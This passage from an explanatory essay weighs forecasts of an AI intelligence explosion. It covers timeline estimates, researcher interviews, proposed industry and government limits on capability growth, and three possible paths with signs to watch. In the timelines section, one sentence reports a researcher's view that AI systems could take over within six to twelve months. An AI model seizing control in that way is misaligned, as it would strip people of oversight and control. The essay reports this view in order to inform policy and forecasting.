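The AI Futures Project has the shortest timeline of the prominent forecasts. On November 10, 2026, Lifland and colleagues wrote that they all expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would choose AI researchers alone over a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance of AI able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given a 50% chance of the superhuman researcher arriving before 2029.

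They used several methods:

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Keep only the runs of their existing model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Extend the recent improvement in research judgment | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the rising research gain from each ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
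| Extend staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |

The agreement is limited evidence because most of these methods extend a recent burst of progress, much of it at one company. METR's assessment was also the largest single influence on the forecasts. If that progress slows, all the dates could be too early. When Lifland and colleagues required their model to match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May as well as a 1.7-fold speed-up in November, its predictions moved later. They also could not reach strong conclusions about why their August model had been wrong.

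Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 not far below 50%. If nobody slows down, Mowshowitz would be surprised but not shocked to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028. Mowshowitz also reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano now thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months.

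These dates are mostly for what AI will be able to do, and an explosion could come later or not at all. In a September 2026 paper, Chan and colleagues, who include OpenAI's chief scientist and an Anthropic co-founder, try to connect AI's abilities to an explosion. They conclude that an explosion is possible but do not forecast a date. By a tentative extrapolation, AI will be able to do research projects lasting months by mid-2028. Chan and colleagues think full automation within a few years is a serious possibility, although GPT-6 still fails at some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that take experienced people hours or days.

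Their calculation also gives a rough deadline for full automation. The first doubling of software quality after full automation takes 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. A 12-month period with five years' worth of progress would then end about a year and a half after full automation. So a lab that automated all its research by mid-2035 could still have an explosion by the end of 2036. If bottlenecks made every doubling take twice as long, the lab would have to finish automating by late 2033.

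The calculation leaves out shortages of compute and data, and its estimate of the returns to research comes from a period when compute was growing rapidly. If that growth slows, the calculation will be less reliable for 2035 than for 2028.

Researchers expressed more doubt in interviews that Field and colleagues conducted in August and September 2025. They cited compute as a possible limit in 11 of the 25 interviews and data in five. In 16, they were somewhat skeptical of explosive growth for technical reasons. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively.

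Most researchers at leading AI companies saw a fairly clear path to automating AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Each group has reasons to distrust the other's view. Company researchers see the newest models first, and some said they had watched earlier objections prove false. But people who believe in rapid progress are more likely to join these companies, which also need to impress investors. Academics are rewarded for criticism, and one said talking about an explosion could make a researcher look like a crackpot.

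The sample was not representative, since Field and colleagues invited 182 people and ten of the 25 who took part came through personal networks or recommendations. The interviews also took place before the recent acceleration. One participant said a tenfold uplift to AI researchers would be a sign that AI could meaningfully contribute to building frontier models, and if Cotra's estimate for Anthropic is right, that uplift has already happened.

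Given their record on AI, larger forecasting panels are not much help in choosing between these views.

### If people choose to slow down

Companies or governments might also prevent an intelligence explosion, whether or not the bottlenecks last. Someone could accept the AI Futures Project's forecast and still expect people to stop before it comes true.

Some of the companies involved are now asking for restraint. Brinsa reports that in September 2026 Amodei called on the industry to slow down. On November 30, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026). The limits would change over time, and a company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each one.

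Such an agreement needs a measure of capability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that gives each correct next word a one-in-four chance has a perplexity of 4, and better predictions lower the number. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. An agreement based on perplexity would also push companies toward reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at tasks without making it better at predicting ordinary text.

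A year earlier, a forecasting researcher whom Field and colleagues interviewed had said that the more concrete a limit is, the less closely it tracks the danger it was meant to prevent. Other participants worried about enforcing such limits, and several preferred mandatory reporting.

Anthropic's safety policy uses a threshold based on the pace of progress. As Cotra describes it, the company reaches the threshold when capabilities advance twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, plausibly because AI is automating research. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. A threshold based on pace is closer to what matters for an explosion, but applying it requires working out how much of the acceleration AI caused. METR could only guess at this after eleven weeks inside the company.

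Governments could make restraint compulsory. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider limiting how fast capabilities can rise, developing ways to pause particular research in data centers, and preparing tools to verify agreements between countries. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. The AI Futures Project had already published proposals for American regulation in August.

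Restraint could prevent an explosion without stopping progress. A limit of 25 ECI points a year would be half the pace of the mildest explosion but would still allow a gain of 250 points in ten years.

To prevent an explosion by 2036, a limit would have to last until then and cover every company capable of starting one. A developer that ignored the limit could gain a large lead, which gives the others a reason to break it too. An agreement made in 2027 would have to last nine years, while cheaper chips and better published methods let more developers reach the frontier. A delay of two or three years would matter most if an explosion would otherwise happen shortly before 2036.

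If restraint works, slow progress afterward will be weak evidence about the bottlenecks. Outsiders might see only that new models had become less impressive, while researchers inside the companies were holding back experiments they expected to succeed.

### Three paths

If nobody deliberately slows AI development, the next ten years could follow any of three broad paths. In the first, progress is fast, but lasting bottlenecks keep it fairly steady. AI takes over more of the research, but harder problems or longer waits for large experiments offset each gain. At twice the earlier pace, ten years would still bring as much progress as 20 years did before.

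In the second path, the present acceleration is temporary. One possible cause is that labs can't keep shifting compute toward reinforcement learning. *METR Time Horizons* reports that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes a sizable share of compute. If that share rose from 1% to 50% in two years while total training compute grew 4.5-fold a year, the compute for reinforcement learning would grow about 32-fold a year. If the share then stayed at 50%, it would grow only 4.5-fold a year.

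If this shift explains the burst, progress should slow soon, because the later stages of training already use more compute than the first. METR had not reported a slowdown by the end of October 2026, but the prediction allows another year for one to appear.

The burst could also fade if AI's contribution stops growing. Suppose each doubling of efficiency takes twice as much research as the last, and hiring and new chips double a lab's research effort every year. The lab then gets one doubling of efficiency a year. If AI doubles the lab's effort, the pace rises at first to two doublings a year, but the research needed for each further doubling also grows twice as fast. To keep up the new pace, AI's contribution has to double every year. If it stays the same, the pace falls to 1.3 times its original level after one year and 1.14 times after two.

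The third path is an explosion, in which AI's contribution keeps growing faster than ideas get harder to find, without faster growth in chips or staff. The table lists signs that would help tell the paths apart. The figures for an explosion assume that the pace doubles every year.

| What to watch | Lasting limits | A burst that fades | An explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pace compared with before late 2025 | Stays near 2 times | Falls back toward 1 | 4 times in 2028, 8 times in 2029 |
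| AI's contribution to research effort | Grows just enough to offset harder ideas | Levels off | Grows faster than ideas get harder |
| Large experiments | Labs keep waiting for their results | Further scaling of one method brings smaller gains | Small tests predict most of the results |
| Open-ended research | People still choose the problems and check the results | Models improve mainly on tasks with clear scores | AI chooses and checks as well as the best researchers |

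The most direct way to track the first two rows would be to repeat METR's assessment each year. METR's first estimate had a range of 1.3 to 3, so a result of 2.5 next year would fit more than one path. A result of 4 in 2028 would be hard to reconcile with lasting limits or a fading burst.

The paths can also follow one another. A burst of progress could fade in 2028 but leave AI capable enough to find a better learning algorithm in 2032, and that algorithm might start an explosion. A slowdown in the next two years would make an explosion by 2036 less likely, but it would leave eight years for progress to accelerate again.

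If compute growth slows around 2030, researchers will be able to test, as they can't today, whether AI progress has depended on larger and larger training runs. If progress slowed too, that would suggest it had. If progress kept speeding up while the supply of chips and staff leveled off, AI research would have become self-sustaining, with several years left before 2036.
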